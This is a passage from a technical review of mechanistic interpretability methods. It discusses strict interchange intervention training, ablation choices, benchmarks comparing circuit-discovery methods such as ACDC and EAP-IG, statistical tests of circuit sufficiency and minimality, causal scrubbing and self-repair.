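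Anders and Garriga-Alonso argue for subset sampling but do not compare models trained with and without it, and they introduce the problem with "we speculate". Gupta and colleagues gave the same argument when they adopted it for the 69 models they later added to their collection. There is good reason to expect backup, because it occurs in ordinary language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating the IOI circuit's 11 regular and backup name movers together changed the model's margin by 1.30, while their separate effects add up to only 0.67.

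Testing every subset is possible only for small groups. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of 14 heads in GPT-2 small on 2,048 pairs of prompts, which made more than 33 million combinations.

### Constant contributions

After strict training on 3x + 2, the off-circuit node B still adds 2 to every answer. Swaps and mean ablation leave that constant in place, but zero ablation removes it, so every answer is too low by 2.

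Gupta and colleagues ran mean and zero ablations on their 16 main models, which they had trained by swapping one off-circuit component at a time. In the table, the two columns of single effects give the largest share of outputs made wrong by ablating any one off-circuit component. The last two columns give the accuracy after ablating all off-circuit components together.

| Task | Single effect, mean | Single effect, zero | Accuracy, all mean-ablated | Accuracy, all zero-ablated |
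|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tokens so far that are "x" | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Fraction of open minus closed tokens | 0.00 | 1.00 | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| Copy the input unchanged | 0.01 | 0.00 | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| Count words by length | 0.00 | 0.11 | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| Label the trend of a number sequence | 0.00 | 0.00 | 95.9% | 94.3% |
| Label tokens as rare, common or frequent | 0.01 | 0.11 | 94.9% | 91.3% |
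| Remove consecutive duplicates | 0.00 | 0.07 | 82.9% | 52.7% |
| Detect spam by keyword | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Extract unique tokens | 0.04 | 0.11 | 88.9% | 54.4% |
| Repeat each token incrementally | 0.00 | 0.01 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Abbreviate each token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 74.1% | 89.1% |
| Check whether token length is odd or even | 0.00 | 0.00 | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| Ratio of vowels to consonants | 0.00 | 0.00 | 80.5% | 78.4% |
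| Alternate capital letters | 0.00 | 0.00 | 91.5% | 98.9% |
| Classify tokens by emoji | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reverse words, with exceptions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 83.7% | 54.8% |

Mean-ablating a single off-circuit component has almost no effect. Zero-ablating one has some effect in half of the models. The effect is largest in the model that compares open and closed tokens, where half of the off-circuit components each change at least 75% of the answers when zero-ablated. In the spam detector, zero ablation misidentifies the circuit, because ablating the components inside it has no effect while ablating one outside it has an effect of 0.10.

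Gupta and colleagues concede that these results may mean their circuits are not entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. In the discussion of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, one commenter argues that the right ablation depends on the question, and that zero ablation is correct when the question is how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch.

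That seems right, and it resolves the simple case. If the claim is that only the circuit carries information about x, B's constant 2 doesn't contradict it, and zero ablation is a bad test. If the claim is that the circuit could do the task with everything else deleted, zero ablation is the right test and the claim is false, but adding 2 to the output's bias and deleting B easily fixes this.

The repair works only if the component's output is constant. Gupta and colleagues report that most off-circuit components with a large effect under zero ablation have small outputs that vary little. But their example, a head in the "x" model with an effect of 0.42, has an output vector with an average length of 1.51 and a spread of 0.55. It is hard to call that output constant when the spread is more than a third of the average. They also say they do not understand the role of an MLP block in the word-counting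 model.

The joint mean ablations are stronger evidence against the circuits. Replacing a constant with its average changes nothing, however many components are ablated, so constant contributions cannot explain the drops in accuracy in that column. (They could if the averages were also taken across token positions, because that would alter a contribution that is fixed at each position but differs between positions.) In the copying model, no off-circuit component has an effect above 0.01 on its own, but mean-ablating all of them together makes more than a third of the answers wrong.

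Backup like that in the majority network could cause this, as could many small shifts that are harmless separately but together push the output past a threshold. Gupta and colleagues favour a third explanation, that replacing so many activations at once puts the network in a state unlike any it normally reaches. The figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. It would help to run the same joint ablations on the later models, which Gupta and colleagues trained with random subsets, but they report only accuracy, IIA and SIIA for those models.

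They also attribute part of the damage in the numerical tasks to the strict tolerance of 0.05. For the "x" model, accuracy after joint mean ablation rises from zero to 28.9% with a tolerance of 0.1, 84.1% with 0.25 and 98.9% with 0.5. This improvement is not very reassuring, because the correct answer is a fraction between 0 and 1, so a network that always answered 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5.

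### One update instead of three

A circuit can also be unclean because training optimised it poorly or stopped too early. Anders and Garriga-Alonso preferred a single combined update to three separate ones, and the combined update depended on a setting of the Adam optimiser.

Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. A setting called beta-2 determines how quickly old values fade from the average. At the default of 0.999, a squared gradient loses half its influence after about 690 steps. At 0.9, this takes about seven. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected that the slow decay at 0.999 was the problem, and found that the single update converged with beta-2 at 0.9. A plausible reason is that SIIT keeps changing which components it swaps, so a weight's gradient can be large on one step and tiny on the next. When the average decays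 slowly, one large gradient keeps that weight's steps small for hundreds of updates.

Gupta and colleagues used the single update and the lower beta-2 for their later models. They say the change makes training more stable, but give no figures for it alone.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also lowered the behaviour weight from 1 to 0.4, the usual strictness weight, so that the two losses that train the model to give the ordinary correct answer count equally. They kept the IIT loss's weight at 1, more than the other two combined, because they consider matching the algorithm the hardest part of training. They also lowered the learning rate steadily from 0.001 to 0.0002 instead of keeping it fixed.

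Their last change affects when training stops. Training ends once the validation scores are perfect, but the original code computed IIA for only one aligned component per validation batch. Suppose a circuit has five components, four of which pass every swap while the fifth passes 90%. Checking one component at random would give 100% four times out of five. Anders and Garriga-Alonso average the IIA over all aligned components, which gives 98% here, so training continues. This is the easiest of their changes to justify without an experiment, since it only makes the measurement more complete.

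### Input pairs that can reveal a fault

Even a complete set of swaps reveals little if the base and source inputs rarely have different correct answers. Anders and Garriga-Alonso ran into this problem when they trained a transformer to decide whether a string of brackets is balanced. The algorithm counts each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. It then makes two checks, which they call the elevation test (the total is zero at the end) and the horizon test (the running total never falls below zero). The string is balanced if it passes both.

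Random strings are nearly always unbalanced, so a network can reach about 99% accuracy by always answering "unbalanced". Random strings are also poorly suited to swaps. Of the 1,024 possible strings of ten brackets, 252 pass the elevation test, 252 pass the horizon test and 42 pass both. With random base and source strings of this length, swapping the result of either test changes the algorithm's answer on only about 8% of pairs.

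Anders and Garriga-Alonso instead built their data from four equal groups: strings that pass both tests, only the horizon test, only the elevation test, or neither. (Their post describes the last group as passing both, evidently a slip.) With this mixture, swapping the result of either test changes the answer on 25% of pairs. This also helps the strictness loss, because if an off-circuit head supplied the result of the elevation test, swapping it would give a wrong answer only on pairs where that result matters. They also trained the model to judge the string so far at every position, which gives it many more labels per string.

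The choice of task can hide faults too. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the benchmark's public models in 2024 and concluded that some tasks did not work as intended and that others required only memorisation. They considered five tasks the most robust: the two numerical tasks, labelling tokens by frequency, removing consecutive duplicates and extracting unique tokens. High scores on a task that a network can memorise are weak evidence that SIIT can install a multi-step circuit.

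### Several circuits in one MLP block

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also used SIIT to put several circuits into one transformer, whereas the earlier models each perform a single task. They prepared four tasks: balancing brackets, checking whether a string has more left than right brackets, removing consecutive duplicates, and extracting unique tokens. They first trained on each task separately to check that a transformer could implement its circuit. In the combined models, circuits for different tasks share MLP blocks but use separate attention heads.

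Every input starts with a token that identifies the task, and the alignment reserves an attention head for reading it. The high-level model runs the algorithm for each task and then uses this token to select the answer. When the alignment maps variables from several algorithms to the same MLP block, swapping that block replaces all of those variables at once.

This changes which loss keeps the circuits apart. A head that only helps to remove duplicates has a role in the combined model, so the strictness loss never swaps it. But if the base input is a bracket string, the high-level model predicts that swapping this head will not change the answer, so the IIT loss penalises any effect the swap has. The strictness loss is therefore needed only for components that no task uses.

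Swaps between tasks cause a new problem because the tasks have different vocabularies. Suppose the bracket task uses the numbers 2 and 3 for its two brackets, while another task uses 2, 3 and 4 for the letters a, b and c. If the base input contains a c and a swap changes its task to brackets, the bracket algorithm receives a 4, which doesn't stand for either bracket.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso decided to replace each invalid token with a random valid one. They had considered swapping only between inputs from the same task, but then no swap would change the task, so the head that reads the task token would learn nothing from swaps. Using only tasks with vocabularies of the same size would have restricted the choice of tasks.

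This also has a drawback. If only the high-level model receives the replacement, as their description suggests, the training label depends on a random choice that isn't in the transformer's input. Some of the remaining IIT loss would then come from noise rather than from a fault in the circuit. Always replacing a given invalid token with the same valid one would avoid this.

Tasks of different lengths can also receive unequal weight in the loss. If half the examples have 15 tokens and half have 10, averaging over all tokens gives the longer task 60% of the weight. Anders and Garriga-Alonso used a fixed length of 15 for all their models to avoid this.

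They hoped that the shared MLP blocks would contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as many neurons in language models are thought to do. They did not have time to check. Tasks that share a block need not share neurons, since a wide block can give each task its own. They expected to need many more tasks or a narrower residual stream to make space scarce.

They also planned to test sparse autoencoders on these models, but noticed that if an autoencoder failed to find the expected features, either the autoencoder could be at fault or SIIT could have failed to install the circuits as intended. The combined models are a promising step towards circuits that coexist with other functions, but nobody has yet shown that they are clean enough to rule out the second explanation.

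### Values outside the normal range

None of these changes makes training cover values that no input produces, although steering or zero ablation can introduce them.

A 2026 series of forum posts explores this in a very small network. *How far can observation take us* describes the set-up, an MLP with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The network is small enough to list every subcircuit, and several solve the task perfectly on their own. A later post in the series changed the values of neurons outside the two leading candidates. Values from the normal range had little effect on the full network's answer, but values far outside it had a large effect, and every candidate failed.

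The network was trained in the ordinary way, so this result is not a failure of SIIT. A transformer might also behave differently. Still, the result shows that passing swaps within the normal range is weak evidence about more extreme values. But extreme values are not always a harder test. When the researchers applied them inside the circuits, most candidates passed, probably because the neurons' activation function levels off and hides the differences between them.

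The follow-up, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, used ordinary inputs again and swapped either a whole candidate circuit or everything outside it. Swapping the circuit did not distinguish the best candidates from one another, but swapping everything else showed that one performed better than the others. This fits the majority example, where the fault appears only when the off-circuit nodes change together. Versions of the best circuit with the same neurons but different connections remained tied.

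Ordinary swaps can create abnormal states by combining normal values, as in the "x and y" network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose joint activations always lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first value from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. SIIT trains the network on combinations like this, so the network can learn to answer correctly on them, but the training does not cover every other kind of intervention.

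Grant and colleagues also construct a network with a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural input. Adding the average difference between two classes to an activation switches the network's decision from one class to the other, but for one of the inputs it does so only by activating this unit. The strictness loss could not remove this unit, just as it could not remove the always-zero unit discussed earlier.

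In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often this happens in four pretrained language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. After each intervention that produced the intended answer, they forced later MLP neurons back into their normal ranges and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. In the unmodified models, standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range activity in at most 0.8% of successful cases. For swaps of a full activation, the figure was 0.0% on every task.

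Liu and Chen tested their check by planting hidden pathways in the same models. It detected 80% to 94% of the cases in which individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. The low figures for unmodified models are therefore good evidence that ordinary swaps rarely rely on extreme values in single neurons, but almost no evidence about whether they rely on unusual combinations of normal values.

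## Checking circuit discovery against known circuits

An automatic circuit-discovery method takes a model and a task and returns a set of connections. Researchers often judge the result against a circuit found by hand, such as the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, but that circuit is a poor standard for comparison. Gupta and colleagues swapped each of GPT-2 small's components on 10,000 IOI examples. Swapping a component of the published circuit made the answer wrong 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for other components, and some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. These averages exclude the first MLP block, which had an effect of 99.9%. The published circuit omits this block because Wang and colleagues did not study the MLP blocks, so a method that correctly included it would receive a lower score.

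A strictly trained model avoids this problem because the researcher chose its circuit before training. Each connection that a method includes or leaves out can therefore be checked against that circuit.

### How the methods choose connections

ACDC (automated circuit discovery) works back from the output towards the input, replacing the signal at each connection with another value, typically the one from a corrupted input. According to *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), it permanently removes a connection if the replacement raises the KL divergence from the full model's output by less than a chosen threshold. Earlier removals stay in place during each test, so if two connections carry the same signal and one is enough, ACDC removes the one it reaches first and keeps the other. The method is slow because it tests connections one at a time.

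Subnetwork probing (SP) keeps the model's weights fixed and puts a gate on each component. Gradient descent adjusts all the gates together to preserve the model's output while closing as many as possible. A stronger penalty on open gates gives a smaller circuit. An edge-level version puts a gate on each connection instead.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of swapping a connection without making the swap. For a connection from component u to component v, the score is

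score = (u's output on the corrupted input − u's output on the clean input) · ∂L/∂(v's input)

L is a loss that measures performance on the task, and the gradient comes from the clean run. EAP scores every connection in only a few passes through the model and keeps those that score above a threshold.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) assumes that performance changes linearly as a connection's value moves from clean to corrupted. Suppose performance equals z up to z = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, and a connection carries z = 2 on the clean input and z = 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing the clean value with the corrupted one lowers performance from 1 to 0, but the slope at z = 2 is zero, so EAP scores the connection zero. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the two values. The average slope in this example is 0.5, which gives 0.5 × (0 − 2)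 = −1, the true effect. Some versions of EAP-IG interpolate between the two inputs, and others between activations inside the model.

### ACDC against the alternatives

Each method has a setting that controls how many connections it keeps. Gupta and colleagues varied this setting and, for each resulting circuit, plotted the share of the known circuit's connections it included against the share of all other connections it included. This gives a ROC curve. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the known circuit ranks above a randomly chosen connection from outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing would give.

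They ran five methods on their 16 main models. The table compares ACDC with each of the others. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen AUROC from ACDC's 16 scores is higher than one randomly chosen from the other method's, so 0.5 means no difference.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| SP, component level | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| SP, edge level | 0.028 | 0.541 |
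| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

Gupta and colleagues stress ACDC's lead over component-level SP because an earlier comparison on a few tasks had found the two about equal. Part of the lead comes from how they scored SP. Component-level SP doesn't choose connections, so they counted a connection as chosen if SP had chosen both of its ends. A chain of four components has three connections, but this rule can count six. SP can therefore be penalized even when it chooses every component correctly. The edge-level version of SP scores much closer to ACDC.

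The paper also concludes that ACDC is substantially better than edge-level SP but statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. The table barely supports that distinction. ACDC's advantage over edge-level SP is, if anything, smaller than its advantage over EAP-IG, and both effect sizes are below the paper's own threshold for a small effect. The p-value of 0.099 does not establish the paper's claim that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, since sixteen models may be too few to detect a difference.

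The paper attributes its p-values to the Mann–Whitney U-test, but they probably come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The Mann–Whitney test ignores which scores come from the same task, and it would give a p-value of about 0.7 for an effect size of 0.541 with 16 scores per method. The Wilcoxon test compares methods task by task, so it can detect a small but consistent lead. It is a sensible test for this design, and plain EAP is clearly the weakest method under either test.

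### Do small gradients bias the result?

Gupta and colleagues suggest that SP and plain EAP did worse because gradients in the strictly trained models were very small. ACDC doesn't use gradients, so it would be unaffected.

Small gradients alone should not hurt EAP, because dividing every gradient by 1,000 leaves the order of the scores unchanged, and AUROC depends only on that order. A more likely problem is the flat region in the example above. For classification tasks, EAP used a cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability. If a model has been trained until it is almost certain of every answer, that difference is close to zero on clean inputs. A straight-line estimate from there can miss large effects. EAP-IG also samples points nearer the corrupted input, where the loss is steeper. For SP, the size of the gradient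 could matter directly, because training balances it against the penalty on open gates, although a range of penalties was tried.

The benchmark may be biased against plain EAP, but not against gradient methods in general, since EAP-IG and edge-level SP both came close to ACDC. Retraining the same models with an earlier stopping point would test for this bias, but the explanation rests on manual inspection of the gradients.

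### How far to trust the answer key

Each model performs one small algorithmic task, so finding its circuit is weak evidence that a method will work on large language models. Gupta and colleagues argue that failure is more informative, because a method that can't find these circuits won't find the right ones in a larger model. This argument holds only if strict training itself didn't cause the failure, and it may have done so for plain EAP.

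The 16 tasks in the comparison include the five that Anders and Garriga-Alonso considered the most robust after finding faults in others. But a ranking based on those five alone could not be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, because even if one method outperformed another on all five, a two-sided signed-rank test would give a p-value of 0.0625.

The answer key is also more reliable for components than for connections, because strict training swaps whole heads and MLP blocks. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that keeping only the connections listed in the benchmark can leave out contributions that survive when whole components are kept. They instead kept every outgoing connection of each circuit component and checked that the result reproduced the benchmark's outputs under three kinds of ablation. The model may therefore use some connections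 that count as errors in the AUROC. Some components are doubtful too. At least one circuit component in the copying model has no measurable effect, so a method could reasonably omit it, but doing so lowers the method's score.

Gupta now calls the project elegant but "completely useless". Gupta points to the resources needed to train and check the models, and says that researchers would have to artificially add properties of larger networks, such as features spread across several components. The criticism of scaling is hard to dispute, since the benchmark still contains nothing close to a language model. "Useless" seems too strong, because researchers still test new methods on the models, though this does not show that the results transfer.

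### The 2026 extension

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* trains a graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a graph, on transformers with labelled circuits, then uses it to predict the circuits of transformers that were not in the training set. The original benchmark had too few distinct circuits for this, so the researchers added the eight models that remained from their 30 candidate programs, seven to the training pool and one to the test set of 16.

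The benchmark can include only circuits that strict training successfully installed. Strict training failed on 21 of the 30 programs, which limits the benchmark's range as well as its size. If harder programs fail more often, the benchmark will make circuit discovery look easier than it is.

On the test set, the graph method reached a median AUROC of 0.946, which fell to 0.926 when the researchers stopped information from passing between connections. They conclude that graph structure can help and that the method is competitive with existing ones, but they do not claim it is the best. A second method, adapted from software for explaining graph networks, reached 0.950 without needing labelled circuits. EAP-IG had a higher median than either. The researchers limit these conclusions to artificial models of this kind.

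Their ranking depends on how they draw the ROC curve. The main version uses ten fixed circuit sizes, but ACDC moved into first place when they used every available threshold instead. The table gives the every-threshold version for the five original methods. It also gives precision (the share of returned connections that are correct) and recall (the share of the circuit found) for circuits no larger than the true one.

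| Method | Median AUROC | Mean AUROC | Median precision | Median recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.956 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.896 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| SP, edge level | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| SP, component level | 0.848 | 0.819 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

Plain EAP does much better here than in the original comparison. The gap between its median and mean suggests that it works well on most tasks and badly on a few. Geng and colleagues found the same pattern across ten of the benchmark's tasks, where they measured how often each discovered circuit gave the same answer as the full model. EAP's circuits averaged more than 95% on eight tasks but 59% and 26% on the other two. EAP's lowest score was on scaling a sequence by its largest element, where ACDC averaged 97% and EAP-IG 100%.

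Every method looks worse in the last two columns. Even the best methods typically find a little under 60% of the true connections when they select a circuit of the right size. AUROC can be high despite this because circuits are sparse. The median circuit in the test set contains 5.7% of its model's connections. In a model with 1,000 connections, 57 of them in the circuit, an AUROC of 0.95 means that a randomly chosen connection from outside the circuit outranks a randomly chosen true one 5% of the time. With 943 connections outside the circuit, the average true connection has about 47 false ones ranked above it, nearly as many as the circuit contains.

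### Other rankings, and what happens in language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that mostly uses ordinary language models, but it includes one model strictly trained to have a known IOI circuit. On this model, EAP-IG scored 0.81 when it interpolated activations and 0.71 when it interpolated inputs, while plain EAP scored 0.73 to 0.78 depending on the type of ablation. Measuring each connection's effect exactly scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 from assigning connections random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples for this slow method, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing several together. Because these results come from only one model, small differences between methods mean little.

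Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, also do well without interventions. They use sparse regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components, and keep the connections that the regression uses. On the 16 original tasks and IOI, they report accuracy similar to that of the best intervention-based methods, with a fraction of the computation. This is a little suspicious, because correlations between activations cannot in general show which information a model uses. Gupta recalls that strict training greatly shrank the outputs of some off-circuit components, which might make them unusually easy to rule out by observation alone.

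Methods' rankings on known circuits do not carry over well to ordinary language models. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, the input-interpolating version of EAP-IG did best on average, although it scored lowest of the EAP variants on the known circuit. Geng and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits matched the full model most often on all ten known-circuit tasks, but on four tasks in pretrained models, the lead was split between EAP-IG, ACDC and edge-level SP.

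ACDC and EAP-IG nearly tie on known circuits, but other studies disagree about which is better. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in the four larger models it tested, ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. *CircuitKIT* (2026) instead found that, on IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP and its variants recovered 60% to 67% of the published heads, while ACDC recovered 13%. *CircuitKIT* attributes ACDC's low score to converting its connections into a fixed number of components, not to the search itself.

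## Testing a circuit in a model that was not trained to have it

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) teaches a network to keep its output the same when its off-circuit components change. Ordinary pretrained models have not had this training, so a researcher can only replace off-circuit activations during the test and see how the model behaves.

Such tests check whether a circuit is sufficient, necessary, or minimal. A circuit is sufficient if the model still performs the task when the researcher replaces everything else. It is necessary if the model fails when the researcher replaces the circuit. It is minimal if every component in it is needed for the circuit to perform the task. A circuit can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, if two heads each carry the complete answer, either one is sufficient but neither is necessary. The whole model is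 always sufficient and necessary, but almost never minimal.

### Exact criteria

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned these conditions into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They treat a circuit as a set of connections. To run the circuit alone, they can set every other connection to zero or to its value on a corrupted prompt. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The corrupted prompt has 1901 in place of 1973, so the ending no longer needs to be above 73.

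Let M(x) be the full model's output on input x, C(x) the circuit's output, and s a score for task performance, such as the logit gap between the two names in indirect object identification (IOI). Their strict version of sufficiency, called equivalence, requires the circuit and the model to outscore each other about equally often:

|P( s(C(x)) > s(M(x)) ) − 1/2| < ε

They set ε to 0.1, so the circuit should have the higher score on 40% to 60% of inputs. This criterion ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every input fails, while one that scores 5 points above the model on half the inputs and 5 points below it on the rest passes.

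The strict test of necessity knocks out the circuit, scores what is left of the model, and checks whether those scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores on the same inputs. This is very demanding, because anything that raises both scores, such as a particularly common name, makes them dependent.

For minimality, they measure how much the score changes when they remove a connection e from the circuit:

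δ(e) = average of |s(C(x)) − s(C₋ₑ(x))|

C₋ₑ is the circuit without e. To judge whether removing e changes the score enough to matter, the test adds a random path to the circuit and removes one of the new connections, which presumably does nothing useful. Repeating this many times shows how much the score changes when an irrelevant connection is removed. A connection counts as unnecessary if the test rejects, at the 5% level and after correcting for the number of connections tested, the hypothesis that its effect exceeds more than 90% of these reference effects.

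A circuit passes each strict test if the data show no significant fault, so passing is easier with a small or noisy dataset. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

### Six published circuits

The tests covered two circuits compiled by Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence. For example, it completes the second "Durs" in "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

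| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" tokens | Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reverse a sequence | Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

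The compiled circuits pass all three tests, which suggests that the tests are not impossibly strict. None of the four circuits from trained models passes the equivalence test, and both GPT-2 circuits fail all three.

Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits reproduced the model's scores significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit that leaves out a tenth of the model's connections will almost certainly lack some of the 963 in the IOI circuit. The comparison does show that the published circuits are better than arbitrary selections.

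A weaker test of necessity compared the damage from knocking out each circuit with the damage from knocking out random sets of connections of the same size. Knocking out any of the four circuits did more damage than knocking out sets drawn from outside that circuit. When the sets could be drawn from anywhere in the model, knocking out the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage.

For IOI and greater-than, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This happened only when the knocked-out connections took their values from corrupted prompts, not with zero ablation. If every connection carries its value from the corrupted prompt, the model gives its normal answer to that prompt, which need not be the worst possible answer. Damage from a knockout is therefore a poor measure of circuit quality by itself.

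Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, without making either less faithful. Both circuits had failed the minimality test. The docstring circuit had passed it, but they could remove a few of its connections too. The reference connections in that model had almost no effect, so a circuit connection could have a larger effect than they did and still contribute very little.

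### Causal scrubbing

The tests above check which connections matter, but not what the components compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests both. The researcher specifies which variable each important component holds and what that variable depends on. The method then resamples every activation that, under this hypothesis, could change without affecting the behaviour.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A records whether the first number exceeds 3, B records whether the second does, and D records whether at least one of them does. Component C and the third number are irrelevant. One scrubbed run could go like this, working back from the output:

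1. Choose a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which D is true.
2. Choose a random input for which D is also true, such as (8, 0, 4). Here A is true and B is false.
3. Compute D using A from an input whose first number exceeds 3, such as (9, 1, 2), and B from one whose second number does not, such as (1, 2, 8). Take C from any input.
4. Compute A and B in the same way. A receives 9 as its first number, but its second and third numbers come from another random input.

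A and B are both true in the reference run, but only A is true in the scrubbed run. This should make no difference if the output depends only on whether at least one of them is true. The researcher averages the model's performance over many scrubbed runs and compares it with normal performance. A large drop means the model uses something the hypothesis treats as irrelevant.

Unlike the interchange test, causal scrubbing never inserts a value that should change the answer. In the three-digit addition example, with input (1, 2, 3), it may take L1 from (3, 0, 7), where a + b is also 3, but not from (4, 5, 6). It can still find faults. If L1 actually holds a + b + c and feeds the output directly, taking L1 from (3, 0, 7) changes the answer from 6 to 10.

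Redwood Research notes that the method cannot rule out every wrong hypothesis. It checks whether a component groups inputs in the same way as the variable it supposedly holds, but doesn't require a translation between the component's activations and the variable's values. Vague hypotheses also pass easily. For example, if a hypothesis treats the whole network as one step that computes the answer, there is almost nothing to resample. A good score is therefore stronger evidence when the hypothesis is specific.

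### Resampling or optimal ablation

Redwood Research argues that zero and mean ablation test the wrong claim, and recommends resampling instead. When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, not that the model would work just as well without it. Resampling keeps the component's usual range of values and breaks only the link between those values and the current input.

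Zero and mean ablation can put the model in an abnormal state, remove variation that later components rely on, and change performance in unpredictable ways. Suppose fixing an irrelevant component at its mean raises a model's numerical estimates by 2. The ablation improves the model's score if its estimates are normally too low and worsens it if they are normally too high, but neither result shows that the component carries useful information.

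The case for resampling is weaker when a component does matter, because resampling then adds false information as well as removing the true information. Suppose x is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and a component passes x directly to the output. Replacing its value with one from a random input gives the wrong sign half the time, for an average squared error of 2. Fixing the component at 0 gives an error of 1, so half of the apparent effect under resampling comes from the false information.

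Optimal ablation, which Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed in 2024, avoids this by using the constant that does the least harm. If A(s) is the component's value on a random source input s, then

minₐ E[Loss(x, a)] ≤ E[Loss(x, A(s))]

The right side is the expected loss under resampling. It is an average over possible constants, so it cannot be lower than the loss with the best constant. Zero and the mean are also constants, so they can't beat the best one. In the earlier example, where a component outputs +1 or −1 into a step that squares it, optimal ablation correctly shows the component to be irrelevant, because replacing its output with 1 leaves the final output unchanged.

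The drawback of optimal ablation is that the researcher has to fit the constants, which means fitting many values at once when hundreds of components are ablated. The constants can't carry information about a particular input, but they can put the remaining components into a favourable state that never occurs in the intact model. Optimal ablation therefore seems better for measuring how much a component contributes, and resampling for testing a claim that it contributes nothing.

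### Off-circuit effects in GPT-2 small

The averages from Gupta and colleagues' IOI swaps in GPT-2 small don't show how much the effects of circuit and off-circuit components overlap. The table gives the quartiles of the node effects, again excluding the first MLP block.

| Components | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the published circuit | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Outside it | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

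A quarter of the components in GPT-2's circuit have effects of 0.8% or less, about the same as a typical component outside it. In the strictly trained IOI model, the median effect of a component in the circuit is 99%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's circuit may be more spread out or contain more redundancy.

The off-circuit figures probably overstate the influence of most of those components, because node effect also counts answers the model gets wrong without a swap. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 0.7% of the prompts Wang and colleagues used. If its error rate here was similar, a component with no influence would also have a node effect of about 0.7%. In that case, all but a few off-circuit components may do almost nothing for this task.

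Small effects inside the circuit are harder to interpret because other heads can take over from a missing one, as the backup name movers do. A component can therefore matter in normal operation and still have little effect when it alone changes.

### Self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, which could plausibly encourage backups.

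A small invented network shows how self-repair affects the three questions. The input x is −1 or 1, and the network should output x.

A = x

B = x − A

output = A + B

On every ordinary input, B is 0 and A supplies the whole answer. The table uses base input 1 and source input −1.

| Intervention | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Replace A, recompute B | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Replace B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
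| Replace A and B | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Replace A, hold B at its base value | −1 | 0 | −1 |

**Necessity.** Replacing A leaves the output correct, so A looks unnecessary even though A alone normally produces that output. Holding B at its base value reveals A's contribution.

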